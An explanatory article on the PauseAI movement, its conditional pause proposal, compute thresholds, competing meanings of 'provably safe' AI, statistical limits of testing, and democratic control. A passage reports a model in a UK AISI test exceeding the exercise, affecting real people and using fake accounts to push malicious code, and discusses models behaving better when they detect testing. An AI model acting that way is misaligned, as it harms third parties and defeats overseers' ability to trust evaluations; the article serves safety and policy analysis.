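# PauseAI's condition for ending an AI pause, and its members' disagreement over whether it could be met

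## PauseAI, its two organizations and what they want paused

PauseAI is an international advocacy movement that campaigns to halt the training of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It sets no end date for the halt, which it wants to last until people know how to build such systems safely and can keep them under democratic control. Two separate organizations campaign under the name. PauseAI Global is a Dutch foundation that coordinates national chapters around the world, and PauseAI US is an American nonprofit with its own leadership.

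### Origins and legal form

Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, he put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the existential risks of AI, meaning human extinction or something close to it. The American company OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its strongest model, two months earlier, and newspapers were just starting to cover the argument over extinction. According to PauseAI's *FAQ*, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern neural networks, quit Google on May 1 to warn about the danger, and a public statement acknowledging it followed on May 30 with signatures from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. PauseAI says its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels on May 23. The protesters asked for an international summit on pausing AI development, and the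 movement now asks for a binding treaty.

PauseAI remains small for the size of its aim. In a 2026 funding appeal, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes of PauseAI Global reported organized groups in more than 15 countries, thousands of supporters and volunteers, and under $600,000 spent since 2023 (*Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*). Its largest protest drew 300 people in London. Boero (2026), in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris*, reported that the French chapter had called a march in Paris for November 14, 2026, from the American embassy to the Chinese one.

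Meindertsma now chairs PauseAI Global's board. Fournes, a former machine learning engineer who also worked in quantitative finance, became the organization's chief executive in December 2025. According to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*, he took a sabbatical when AI capabilities jumped after 2022, joined the movement in November 2023 and later led its French chapter. Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US and is its executive director. She trained as an evolutionary biologist, then studied wild animal welfare at the think tank Rethink Priorities. She got involved through a March 2023 open letter that called for a pause on large AI experiments. In *Holly Elmore*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the letter, she wrote that after it appeared she saw something she could take on that nobody was trying.

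PauseAI US is separate from the Dutch foundation and slightly older. It became a California public benefit nonprofit on January 24, 2024, according to PauseAI's *Legal information*. A later edition, PauseAI's *Legal Information*, dates Stichting PauseAI, the foundation behind PauseAI Global, to February 13, 2024. A British company, PauseAI UK Ltd, preceded both by a few weeks. The reasons for having several entities were practical. In *Legal entitiy / entities for PauseAI*, a planning thread on the movement's Discord server, an organizer living in the Netherlands argued that separate national bodies would make it easier to hire people, with a central one to coordinate them, and pointed out that Greenpeace also has its legal seat in the Netherlands.

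In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, Elmore wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that PauseAI was the name of the whole movement and that her organization was "a separate legal entity from the other PauseAIs". PauseAI Global's charter, PauseAI (2026), describes a federation in which local groups and chapters share a mission and a message but keep a good deal of autonomy. PauseAI Global cut its ties with PauseAI US in a post titled *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*.

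PauseAI Global maintains the website that carries the detailed pause proposal, so the proposal's numerical limits are PauseAI Global's. PauseAI US, in its listing on the volunteering site Idealist, asks more simply for a pause on frontier AI development "until it is safe to proceed".

### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. GPT-4 was frontier AI in the spring of 2023 but is far behind the frontier at the end of 2026. "General-purpose" excludes narrow systems, which do one kind of job, such as recognizing tumors in scans or recommending films.

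Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence, a further step, is an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. PauseAI mainly fears superintelligence. In answering whether GPT-4 was going to kill everyone, it wrote that current models were not an existential threat and that most of the next ones probably would not be either. But it said that if companies kept building stronger systems, one of them eventually would be.

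Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. It is difficult because developers train these systems rather than writing rules for their behavior. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until the model performs well on huge amounts of data. Good performance in training does not show how the system will behave in situations that training did not cover, or once it is capable enough to act against the people supervising it. PauseAI wants controls on both training and deployment, the later step of putting a trained model into use, but the pause itself applies to training.

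### Fixed-term pause, conditional pause, permanent ban

"Pause" covers more than one policy, and the differences appear when somebody wants to start again.

A fixed-term pause ends on a set date. The best-known call for one is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It came out a week after GPT-4 and asked all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for "at least 6 months". More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Six months was a minimum, and the letter also said that powerful systems should be developed only once developers are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. That was an early form of a condition, but the letter still defined the pause it requested by a number of months.

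PauseAI wants a conditional pause, which ends only when stated conditions are met, however long that takes. Its *Theory of Change* states the aim as "Globally halt frontier AI development until we know how to do it safely", and democratic control is the other condition. Elmore, who took her cue from the letter, also left out its time limit. The treaty she described to the Future of Life Institute would last until representative oversight exists and development can proceed safely.

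When a six-month term runs out, training resumes unless governments agree to extend the pause, and a single reluctant government may be enough to prevent an extension. Under a conditional pause, training stays stopped until somebody shows that the conditions hold, so whoever wants to build has the burden of proof. A conditional pause has no maximum length, and PauseAI accepts in its proposal that it will never end if nobody meets the conditions.

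Even if its condition for ending could never be met, a pause differs from a permanent ban, which would end only if legislators repealed it, however good the safety results were. Stop AI, an activist group formed in Oakland, California, in 2024, is closer to supporting a permanent ban, since it seeks a ban on developing AGI. Governments could also combine a time limit with conditions by halting training for a fixed number of years and setting up a body at the start to write the conditions for resuming. They would then not have to agree on a definition of "safe" before halting training.

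### What the proposal covers

PauseAI Global revises its proposal from time to time and prints a date on each version. The one of October 9, 2024, PauseAI (2024), asks for a pause on "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". It gives three tests, and a model that meets any one of them counts as more powerful:

- it has more than 10^12 parameters, that is, a trillion;
- its training takes more than 10^25 operations;
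- its expected capabilities exceed GPT-4's.

A training operation, or FLOP (floating-point operation), is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying or adding two numbers, that a chip performs while the model learns. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25. Ten thousand such chips, working without interruption, would need under twelve days. A limit of 10^25 operations therefore affects almost no one except organizations with large data centers, which inspectors can find.

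The first two tests overlap but are not redundant. By a common rule of thumb, training a model with N parameters on D tokens (the word fragments that developers split text into) takes about 6 × N × D operations. A model with 10^12 parameters would therefore reach the limit of 10^25 operations after training on roughly 1.7 × 10^12 tokens. If it trained on less text, it would stay under the operations limit but still reach the parameter limit.

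For many recent models, the parameter and computing tests are even more likely to disagree, because these models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and the formula counts only that fraction. A model with slightly over 10^12 parameters, of which 3 × 10^10 are active at a time, would take about 2.7 × 10^24 operations to train on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens. That is roughly a quarter of the computing the proposal allows, but the model would still exceed the parameter limit. The capability test covers the opposite case, a small model that has GPT-4's abilities but took far less computing to train because its makers found a better method.

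Article IV of a draft treaty on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets a stricter limit than PauseAI does. It would let countries train AI without oversight only below 10^22 operations, a thousandth of PauseAI's figure. Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, an international agency could presume approval for certain activities. Anything larger would need a special exception and the agency's supervision.

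PauseAI also proposes a lower threshold, which gets less attention. Its proposed international agency would approve new training runs "above a certain size", and PauseAI gives 1 billion parameters as an example. That is a thousandth of the trillion-parameter limit, and models of that size run on an ordinary laptop. Developers would need permission to train models between the two thresholds, and could train models above the upper one only if they could guarantee safety. PauseAI says it wants to stop "only the development of the largest general-purpose AI systems". This is true of the ban but not of the licensing, which at the example figure would cover a great many university projects and small companies.

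Critics of a pause argue that researchers learn how to make AI safe partly by building it, so a halt with no exceptions would also stop safety work. This is a reason PauseAI wants a permit system rather than a flat prohibition. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* gives the power to approve particular training runs as one answer to the critics.

The proposal exempts narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. The exemption is harder to apply to a very large model for driving cars or predicting the behavior of molecules, which might exceed 10^12 parameters or 10^25 operations without being general in any ordinary sense. The proposal offers no test for generality apart from size and capability, so an agency would have to settle such cases itself. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft lets the agency's executive council authorize exceptions by a two-thirds vote, with self-driving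 vehicles and medical technology among the examples.

The proposal also includes measures that would apply alongside the pause and do not depend on any threshold. PauseAI would forbid training on copyrighted material and make developers liable for crimes people commit with their systems. It argues that both measures would slow the field or give developers more reason to be careful.

### Freeze or rollback

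PauseAI dropped GPT-4 from the headline in the version of February 4, 2025 (PauseAI, 2025). The pause, which this version calls "temporary", now applies to "the most powerful general AI systems". The change looks considerable, because a threshold set at GPT-4 stays at the level OpenAI reached in March 2023, while one set at "the most powerful" rises as more powerful systems are released.

The 2025 version changes much less further down the page. It keeps the limits of 10^12 parameters and 10^25 operations. Only the capability test is new, with a score of 86% on MMLU replacing the comparison with GPT-4. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam for AI models that covers 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. OpenAI had reported a score of 86.4% for GPT-4 when it released the model, so PauseAI had in effect kept the same threshold without naming GPT-4.

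The headline and the thresholds no longer cover the same models, because public models are now far past GPT-4 and 86% on MMLU no longer singles out the frontier. Suppose a treaty with the February 2025 thresholds took effect at the end of 2026. Both the headline and the thresholds would stop a company from training a stronger successor to its best model without a guarantee of safety. But the thresholds would also stop a company from training a cheaper model that only equaled its present one, and a laboratory from training a modest model, well under both size limits, that it expected to score 87% on MMLU. The headline alone would allow both.

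PauseAI is clearer about what would happen to models already in use. It says that "almost all currently existing AI would be legal under our proposal", and that the ban is on "more powerful general AI systems", which describes a freeze. When PauseAI wrote this, people were asking about GPT-4, and freezing the frontier meant nearly the same thing as drawing a line at GPT-4. Today the thresholds, read literally, would let existing models keep running but limit new training to about the level of 2023.

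Under such a rule, companies could keep selling models they had trained before the treaty, but no competitor could legally train an equal, a side effect PauseAI presumably does not want. The proposal also leaves open whether further training of an existing model counts as a new run, which is a large gap because developers now get much of a model's ability from work they do after its initial training.

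The proposal would allow deployment only once a model shows no dangerous capabilities. This clause might also apply to models already on the market, which could force some running services offline. The wording "almost all" is consistent with that. However, the 2025 version labels the clause "Pre-deployment evaluation", which suggests that it applies only to new releases.

On balance, the freeze is the better reading of what PauseAI wants, and the thresholds seem to describe the 2023 frontier and to have been left in place since. The organization's later language supports this reading. In 2026 PauseAI was still summarizing the proposal on its website as a pause on "the most powerful general AI systems", and da Rui and Fournes describe their goal as a global moratorium on training "the most capable systems". Both phrases are relative and don't specify a model or number.

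Relative terms make a pause harder to enforce. Inspectors can estimate how many operations a training run will take before it starts, from the number of chips and the time booked. But they can only forecast whether the resulting model will be more powerful than today's best one, and the developer is usually in the best position to bias that forecast. A treaty would eventually need a number, and somebody would have to decide whether to set it at the current frontier or below.

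Any limit on training compute would loosen over time, because better algorithms get more ability out of each operation and better chips make each operation cheaper. PauseAI expects that potentially superintelligent models will one day cost a few thousand dollars or less to train, perhaps on consumer hardware, at which point tracking data centers would not help much. In the long term, it would therefore consider restricting the publication of more efficient training algorithms and limiting advances in hardware, through controls on chip design and on lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon. These ideas were still in the proposal in April 2026, when PauseAI (2026) defended limits on publication by comparing them with the handling of dangerous research in biosecurity. They are the most far-reaching part of the program, since they would restrict the work of scientists and chipmakers,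 including those who have never trained a large model.

The AI researcher Nora Belrose has argued that if chips keep improving while training is paused, lifting the pause all at once would let developers use years of accumulated improvement immediately, and AI capabilities could jump suddenly instead of growing gradually. In *Mitigating pause failures*, PauseAI calls this a serious concern but thinks there are strong arguments that such a jump is unlikely. It would also pause the relevant improvements in computing, and it insists that the pause should not end, whatever the hardware, until people know how to build safe AI.

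## What "safe" would have to mean before a pause ended

PauseAI has described the safety required to end a pause in at least four ways, and evidence that satisfied one description would not always satisfy another. In the headline of its October 2024 proposal, PauseAI asks for a pause "until we know how to build them safely". Later in the same proposal, it would allow training above its thresholds only if developers can guarantee the system's safety. In its FAQ, PauseAI wants the ban to last until "we know how to build provably safe AI". *Pausing AI Development Might Go Wrong. How to Mitigate the Risks?*, its page on the dangers of a badly designed pause, requires "a broad consensus that we know how to develop frontier AIs safely".

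### From consensus to proof

Consensus is the loosest of these standards of evidence because it depends only on what experts believe. A survey could establish it, and the experts might base their confidence on anything from a theorem to a few years without accidents. Consensus could still take a long time to reach, since the estimates PauseAI cites from AI safety researchers for the chance that superintelligence leads to a very bad outcome range from 2% to 97%. A preview build of PauseAI's page *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* uses the softer phrase "good enough consensus", but there the experts would have to agree that people can develop aligned AI however powerful it is. That requires less agreement about a much bigger claim, since a method that works on next year's model might fail on a superintelligence.

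Knowing how to build something safely means having a reliable method. Engineers have one for bridges, as shown by a theory that predicts which designs will fail and a long record of bridges that stood. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers achieved this without proving that any particular bridge would never fall. The equivalent for AI would be a theory of training that could forecast how a new and more capable system will behave, and a series of such forecasts that came true.

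A guarantee is stricter because it applies to a particular system, and PauseAI wants it before training starts. The model does not exist yet at that point, so nobody can test it. The developer would have to base the guarantee on the training method, on smaller models, or on barriers around the system that would work whatever the training produced. An inspector could reasonably ask for a number, such as a maximum probability of serious harm per year, and the reasoning behind it.

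"Provably safe" is the strictest wording if "provably" has its mathematical meaning. The developer would then need a formal proof or something comparable, and no number of successful tests would be enough.

PauseAI probably did not intend these distinctions. On the page where it asks for a broad consensus, it also says it wants development to resume when "provably safe AI becomes possible", and describes a pause "until we can prove AI can be built safely". In everyday speech, proving something just means showing it convincingly. But the wording affects how long a pause would last. PauseAI uses "provably safe" in response to a worry it attributes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that a pause could turn into a taboo and last too long. It thinks a clear condition for resuming would prevent this, but taken literally, "provably safe" is the condition least likely to end a pause soon.

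### How a proof of safety would work

Some researchers mean "provably safe" literally. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argued that mathematical proof is the best tool people have for controlling AGI, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but a simple program can check it line by line. People could therefore demand proofs from an AI they do not trust, and if a proof passed the check, the AI's aims in writing it would not matter.

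Tegmark and Omohundro's plan relies on proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that running it will satisfy certain formal requirements. The idea comes from the computer scientist George Necula's 1998 thesis. They would use AI to discover useful algorithms, have AI rewrite them as proof-carrying code, and build chips that refuse to run anything else. They expected that most of the software finally deployed would not be neural networks, whose inner workings they considered too messy to verify. If they are right, proving safety might require developers to replace the kind of system that a pause would stop, not just improve it.

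Dalrymple and colleagues, a group of 17 that included Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, worked the idea into a broader framework called guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically what effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification within the world model, and produces a certificate that other people can audit.

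One of their easier cases is a DNA synthesizer, which makes strands of DNA to order, designed so that it provably cannot make certain pathogens. The specification could be a list of forbidden sequences and a rule for what counts as a match. The world model would describe the machine, including its control software and the ways a customer might submit an order. The verifier would check a proof that no order could make the machine produce a listed sequence. An inspector who accepted the list and the description of the machine would not have to trust whoever wrote the software.

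If the specification instead said that the machine must never make anything that could start an epidemic, the world model would have to cover human cells, immunity, travel and whatever the customer does with the parcel. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human biology that somebody has to observe. A general-purpose AI produces advice, code and plans, so its world model would have to include much of what people do with them.

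The framework by Dalrymple and colleagues ranks verifiers from level 0, which offers no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which offers a proof short enough for people to read. The lower levels consist of various kinds of testing. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the range of possible situations it has not yet covered. At level 9, it gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, meaning that the true probability cannot be higher within the world model. A proof that failure is impossible is the special case in which the bound is zero.

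Under this definition, PauseAI's two strictest wordings mean nearly the same thing, since a rigorous bound of one failure in ten million would count as a guarantee. The framework also offers a way to give a guarantee before training. It does not depend on how developers made the AI, and the guarantee can cover the AI together with the hardware and software around it. Engineers could install a verifier before the AI exists, to check every output before anyone acts on it. The guarantee would cover an escape during training only if the world model also described the data center and the people who work there.

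### The model and the world

A proof of this kind is about the world model, so if the model leaves something out, a system can satisfy its specification on paper and still do harm. This has already happened on a small scale. Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the underlying hardware. They also consider the broader objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough.

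Part of their answer is to include the doubt in the calculation. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and the proof covers n steps, the system will meet its specification in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million, that gives 99% over 10,000 steps but only about 37% over a million. Getting back to 99% over a million steps would require an ε of about one in a hundred million. The formula prevents a developer from presenting a proof as a certainty, but somebody has to estimate ε separately because the proof doesn't provide it.

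People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behavior could be both readable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would itself amount to an AGI. They suggest listing a set of things people might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This avoids having to predict what anyone will do, but it may also make useful systems impossible to approve, because a wide enough set will include harmful uses of almost any helpful output.

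They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is less convincing, because an AI trying to seize power would need only one plan that worked, while a verifier has to rule out every such plan. And even if a neural network contains an accurate model of the world, inspectors can't use that model unless they can read it.

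Their best reply is that the objection applies to every approach. Anyone who declares an AI system safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least puts those assumptions in writing, so other people can challenge them. That is a good reason to prefer the framework to informal argument. But even with a proof, an agency deciding whether to lift a pause would still have to judge whether the assumptions were good enough.

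*On Controllability of AI* (2020) includes a more radical version of the objection, from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought the next revision of physics might make a safety proof irrelevant. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate within known domains, and that a specification could forbid taking the system outside those domains. Physics is probably the smallest difficulty here, since a world model is far more likely to be wrong about people. Some critics go further and hold that no AGI could ever be safe.

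### Cheaper proofs and the missing specification

Tegmark and Omohundro divided the production of proof-carrying code into four tasks: discovering the algorithms, writing the specification, generating code that meets it, and proving that the code does so. In 2023 they called the last two the really hard ones. The best automatic system they cited had proved 82.6% of the theorems in MetaMath, a library of formal mathematics, and they thought AI might soon overtake people at proving theorems. They were largely right. In 2026 AI agents wrote complete computer-checked proofs of major results, including Fermat's Last Theorem, and finished some of the proofs within days. People can rely on such a proof without following every step. Dalrymple and colleagues note that they only need to understand the proof checker, which can be written by humans in a few hundred lines of code.

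Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line: no three positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians agreed for centuries on what a proof would have to establish, even though they didn't have one. No one has an equivalent statement of what a proof of AI safety would have to establish.

Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but someone would then need a way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. A measurable substitute is easier to write down but also easier to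 game, a problem economists know as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. For example, if the rule were that no user may enter a hospital within a week of taking the advice, a capable system could comply by persuading sick people not to go.

Engineers can already specify limited properties precisely, such as that nobody may log in without valid credentials, or that a chip must stop working outside a certain place or after a certain date. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend starting with such cases. If developers proved many such properties together, they might confine a powerful AI quite well without defining harm. It is unclear whether PauseAI's phrase "provably safe AI" would cover a system confined in this way.

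AI could also help write the specifications, by suggesting new ones or finding situations where two candidates give different results. Tegmark and Omohundro expected that kind of help but wanted people to stay in charge of this task, because a proof checker only compares a proof with a formal statement. If the statement omits some kind of harm, even a flawless proof won't cover it, and making proofs easier to produce would not reveal the omission.

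### What clean test results establish

Developers currently rely mostly on testing, including red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. PauseAI would make testing part of the approval process but warns that "fully relying on model evaluations is not enough".

If a system fails with the same probability p on each use, independently of its other uses, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The largest failure rate compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the value of p that makes this chance 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that value is close to 3/n when n is large.

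After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests do not show that. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. Even then, a service with 100 million uses a day could fail 100 times a day. That might be acceptable if a failure is a bad recipe, but not if it is a working design for a weapon.

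Dalrymple and colleagues use a looser version of the same reasoning. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, they write, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. At 95% confidence, the bound would be three per million miles. A car that fails once per million miles on average would pass the test about 37% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Ten thousand rewordings of one question amount to far fewer than ten thousand independent trials. Real conditions also change. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them. Hostile users make the problem worse because they search for inputs that cause failures. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

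The bound fails if a system behaves differently when it recognizes a test. A model might recognize every test and never misbehave during one, but misbehave in one out of a hundred real uses. All 10,000 trials would then be clean, and the formula would give a bound of 300 failures per million, while the real rate would be 10,000 per million. Running more trials would make the bound more misleading, since it would keep falling while the real rate stayed the same.

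Current models have made this a practical problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked the company's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness that they were being tested. Either could produce the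 same test results, but only better training would be a reason to think the models are safer in ordinary use.

### How far present assurance goes

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a leading developer currently argues that its models are safe enough. On misalignment, Anthropic considers it unlikely that its models have strong hidden capabilities, and very unlikely that they have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. It expects little harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and believes that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Some of the support for these claims comes from experience with its earlier models. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models notice when they are being tested more often than it believes, and that their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

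These claims are all expert judgments with supporting evidence, not proofs or sound bounds in the sense of guaranteed safe AI, and they can be revised in either direction. A blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought on balance that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident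 that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

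For PauseAI's purposes, the reason for the low rating matters more than the rating. Lifting a pause would allow companies to train more capable systems, and if a model is judged safe because its capabilities are limited, that is very little reason to think its successor would be safe. A developer could be right that its present models pose little risk and still have almost no evidence to show an agency deciding whether training should resume.

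METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers another part of the report, on the risk that AI will speed up AI research itself. METR had far more access than before, and again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together. Outside experts, unlike a regulator with legal powers, could not insist on seeing such material,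 so they would find it hard to form a well-founded consensus.

Developers today also decide for themselves what to do when their assurance of safety is weak. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the latest version of the company's scaling policy drops its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Under a conditional pause, a company that could not give enough assurance would have to wait.

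### A tolerable level of risk

If neither proof nor present testing gives a usable standard, governments could set a maximum risk and require developers to show that they are below it. Dalrymple and colleagues include such a rule for society as a whole in their definition of guaranteed safe AI. Their rule is a risk curve, which limits how often per year events of a given size may happen. Ideally, they write, the public would set these limits through deliberation.

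PauseAI's reasoning allows for a limit of this kind. In *Pausing AI Development Might Go Wrong*, it accepts that people must "balance the risks with the costs of pausing", which include other existential risks that AI might have helped humanity avoid. There would be nothing to balance if the only acceptable risk were zero. In its FAQ, PauseAI asks readers whether they would board an airplane that its engineers gave a 14% chance of crashing. It expects them to refuse, but neither the FAQ nor the October 2024 proposal gives a percentage that would be acceptable.

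The 14% is the average probability of very bad outcomes from superintelligence that AI researchers gave in a survey, and the median was 5%. A treaty that allowed training once experts put the risk below 10% would therefore permit it if governments used the median but not if they used the average. The average among AI safety researchers was 30%, so the choice of experts could also decide the result before anyone looked at a particular system.

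The limit would also have to apply to the combined risk from all approved systems. If an agency approved 50 systems, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be almost 5%. With about eight billion people alive, even a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone means 800,000 expected deaths, which many voters would find intolerable.

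Tests alone could not show that a system was under a limit of one in a million. By the 3/n rule, that would take about three million independent trials in situations where the system could cause a catastrophe, and any failed trial would itself be a catastrophe. The evidence would have to come from a verified world model, or from a theory of AI systems as dependable as the one engineers have for bridges. A risk limit would therefore require most of the scientific work that a proof does. But developers could finish that work, because they would only have to get the risk below a stated number, not rule out every conceivable failure.

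A risk limit is therefore a workable reading of "guaranteed", and more realistic than literal proof, provided the treaty also specifies how developers must estimate the risk. Otherwise they could submit informal estimates like Anthropic's "low". Under PauseAI's permit system, an agency could begin cautiously by approving one training run slightly above the previous limit. It could require the developer to predict the new model's behavior in writing beforehand, and refuse the next permit if the predictions were wrong.

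## What "democratic control" would require

PauseAI's condition for ending the pause requires democratic control as well as safety. In October 2024, it wrote that even if people learn to build controllable, safe AI, they should "only build and deploy such technology with strong democratic control". It reasoned that a superintelligence would be too powerful for a single company or country to control.

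Safety research alone cannot meet this requirement. Even a superintelligence proven to be perfectly aligned with its owner's wishes could harm other people, because the owner might wish to win every future election or ruin every competitor.

Other treaty supporters have proposed two similar requirements. The preamble of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a 2023 draft, would allow human-level AI only once the international community is confident that people can control it and that the necessary governance measures exist. PauseAI defines "strong democratic control" no more precisely than the draft defines "necessary", so the phrase's meaning comes mostly from the institutions PauseAI proposes.

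### The treaty and the agency

In its October 2024 proposal, PauseAI wanted every UN member state to sign a treaty. If all 193 had to sign before it took effect, any one of them could block it by refusing. In the February 2025 version, PauseAI tried to remove this problem by asking for a new way of making treaties that is fast, involves both the United States and China, and is "impervious to vetoes by any single country". It still wanted buy-in from all countries. Since a treaty generally binds only the states that consent to it, the only way to avoid a veto is to start without the country that refuses and work toward universal membership. PauseAI says in its theory of change that a few countries could begin a treaty and others join later, as happened with blinding laser weapons and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

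The objection to vetoes has a precedent in the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would have controlled atomic energy, and no great power could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union rejected it. Rufo Guerreschi leads a coalition that wants a version of the plan for AI, and he lists PauseAI Global among the coalition's 10 member organizations.

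The treaty would set up an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. PauseAI's agency would approve new training runs above a certain size, approve deployments after testing, and hold periodic meetings about progress in safety research. These powers go well beyond the IAEA's. The IAEA checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, but national regulators decide whether a reactor may operate. When IAEA inspectors find a violation, the agency's board can refer the case to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a response. An agency that copied this arrangement would bring back the veto PauseAI wants to get rid of, and the United States and China would both have one.

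PauseAI's plan for finding secret training runs relies mainly on tracking the supply of chips. It says Nvidia designs virtually all the chips that developers use for training, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. That overstates Nvidia's position, since Google trains its models on chips it designs itself, but TSMC makes those too. Inspectors could count the chips leaving the factories, follow them to data centers, and compare each center's electricity use with the work its operator has declared. Some chips could report their own location or activity. PauseAI would add financial intelligence and rewards for whistleblowers, which might reveal a project missing from the hardware records.

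All of this would show whether somebody was training a forbidden model, but would reveal much less about who controlled an approved one. To determine that, inspectors would have to know who holds the model's parameters, who can change its instructions, and whether anyone has changed them since the agency approved it. PauseAI's verification methods include inspections of AI developers, which could cover these questions, but the proposal presents them as a way to detect dangerous training runs.

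PauseAI also describes a way to pause AI without a treaty. It argues that training everywhere would stop if Nvidia, TSMC or ASML stopped supplying the industry, and campaigners could lobby those companies or the governments with power over them. Such a pause might come sooner, but it would have no member states or agency. The company or government that started it could end it by letting sales resume. The democratic-control clause is supposed to prevent a single company or country from making that decision.

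### Who would end the pause

PauseAI doesn't say who would decide that both conditions had been met. The agency is the obvious candidate. If it decided, the pause might never formally end. The agency would accept a developer's guarantee and approve a training run above the limit, which would end the pause for that system but leave it in force for the rest. The agency's staff might be well qualified to assess a safety proof, but they would also be deciding whether humanity should build a superintelligence, and nobody would have elected them to do that.

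PauseAI's April 2026 proposal gives governments a larger role. In it, PauseAI names the body the AI Safety Agency and lets "a sufficiently large coalition of opposing countries" veto the deployment of a superhuman system even if it is safe. The coalition could also object to the details, including the instructions operators give the system and the values they instill in it. This veto is PauseAI's most concrete account of democratic control. It would keep one country from imposing its system on everyone else, without requiring governments to agree on what the system should do.

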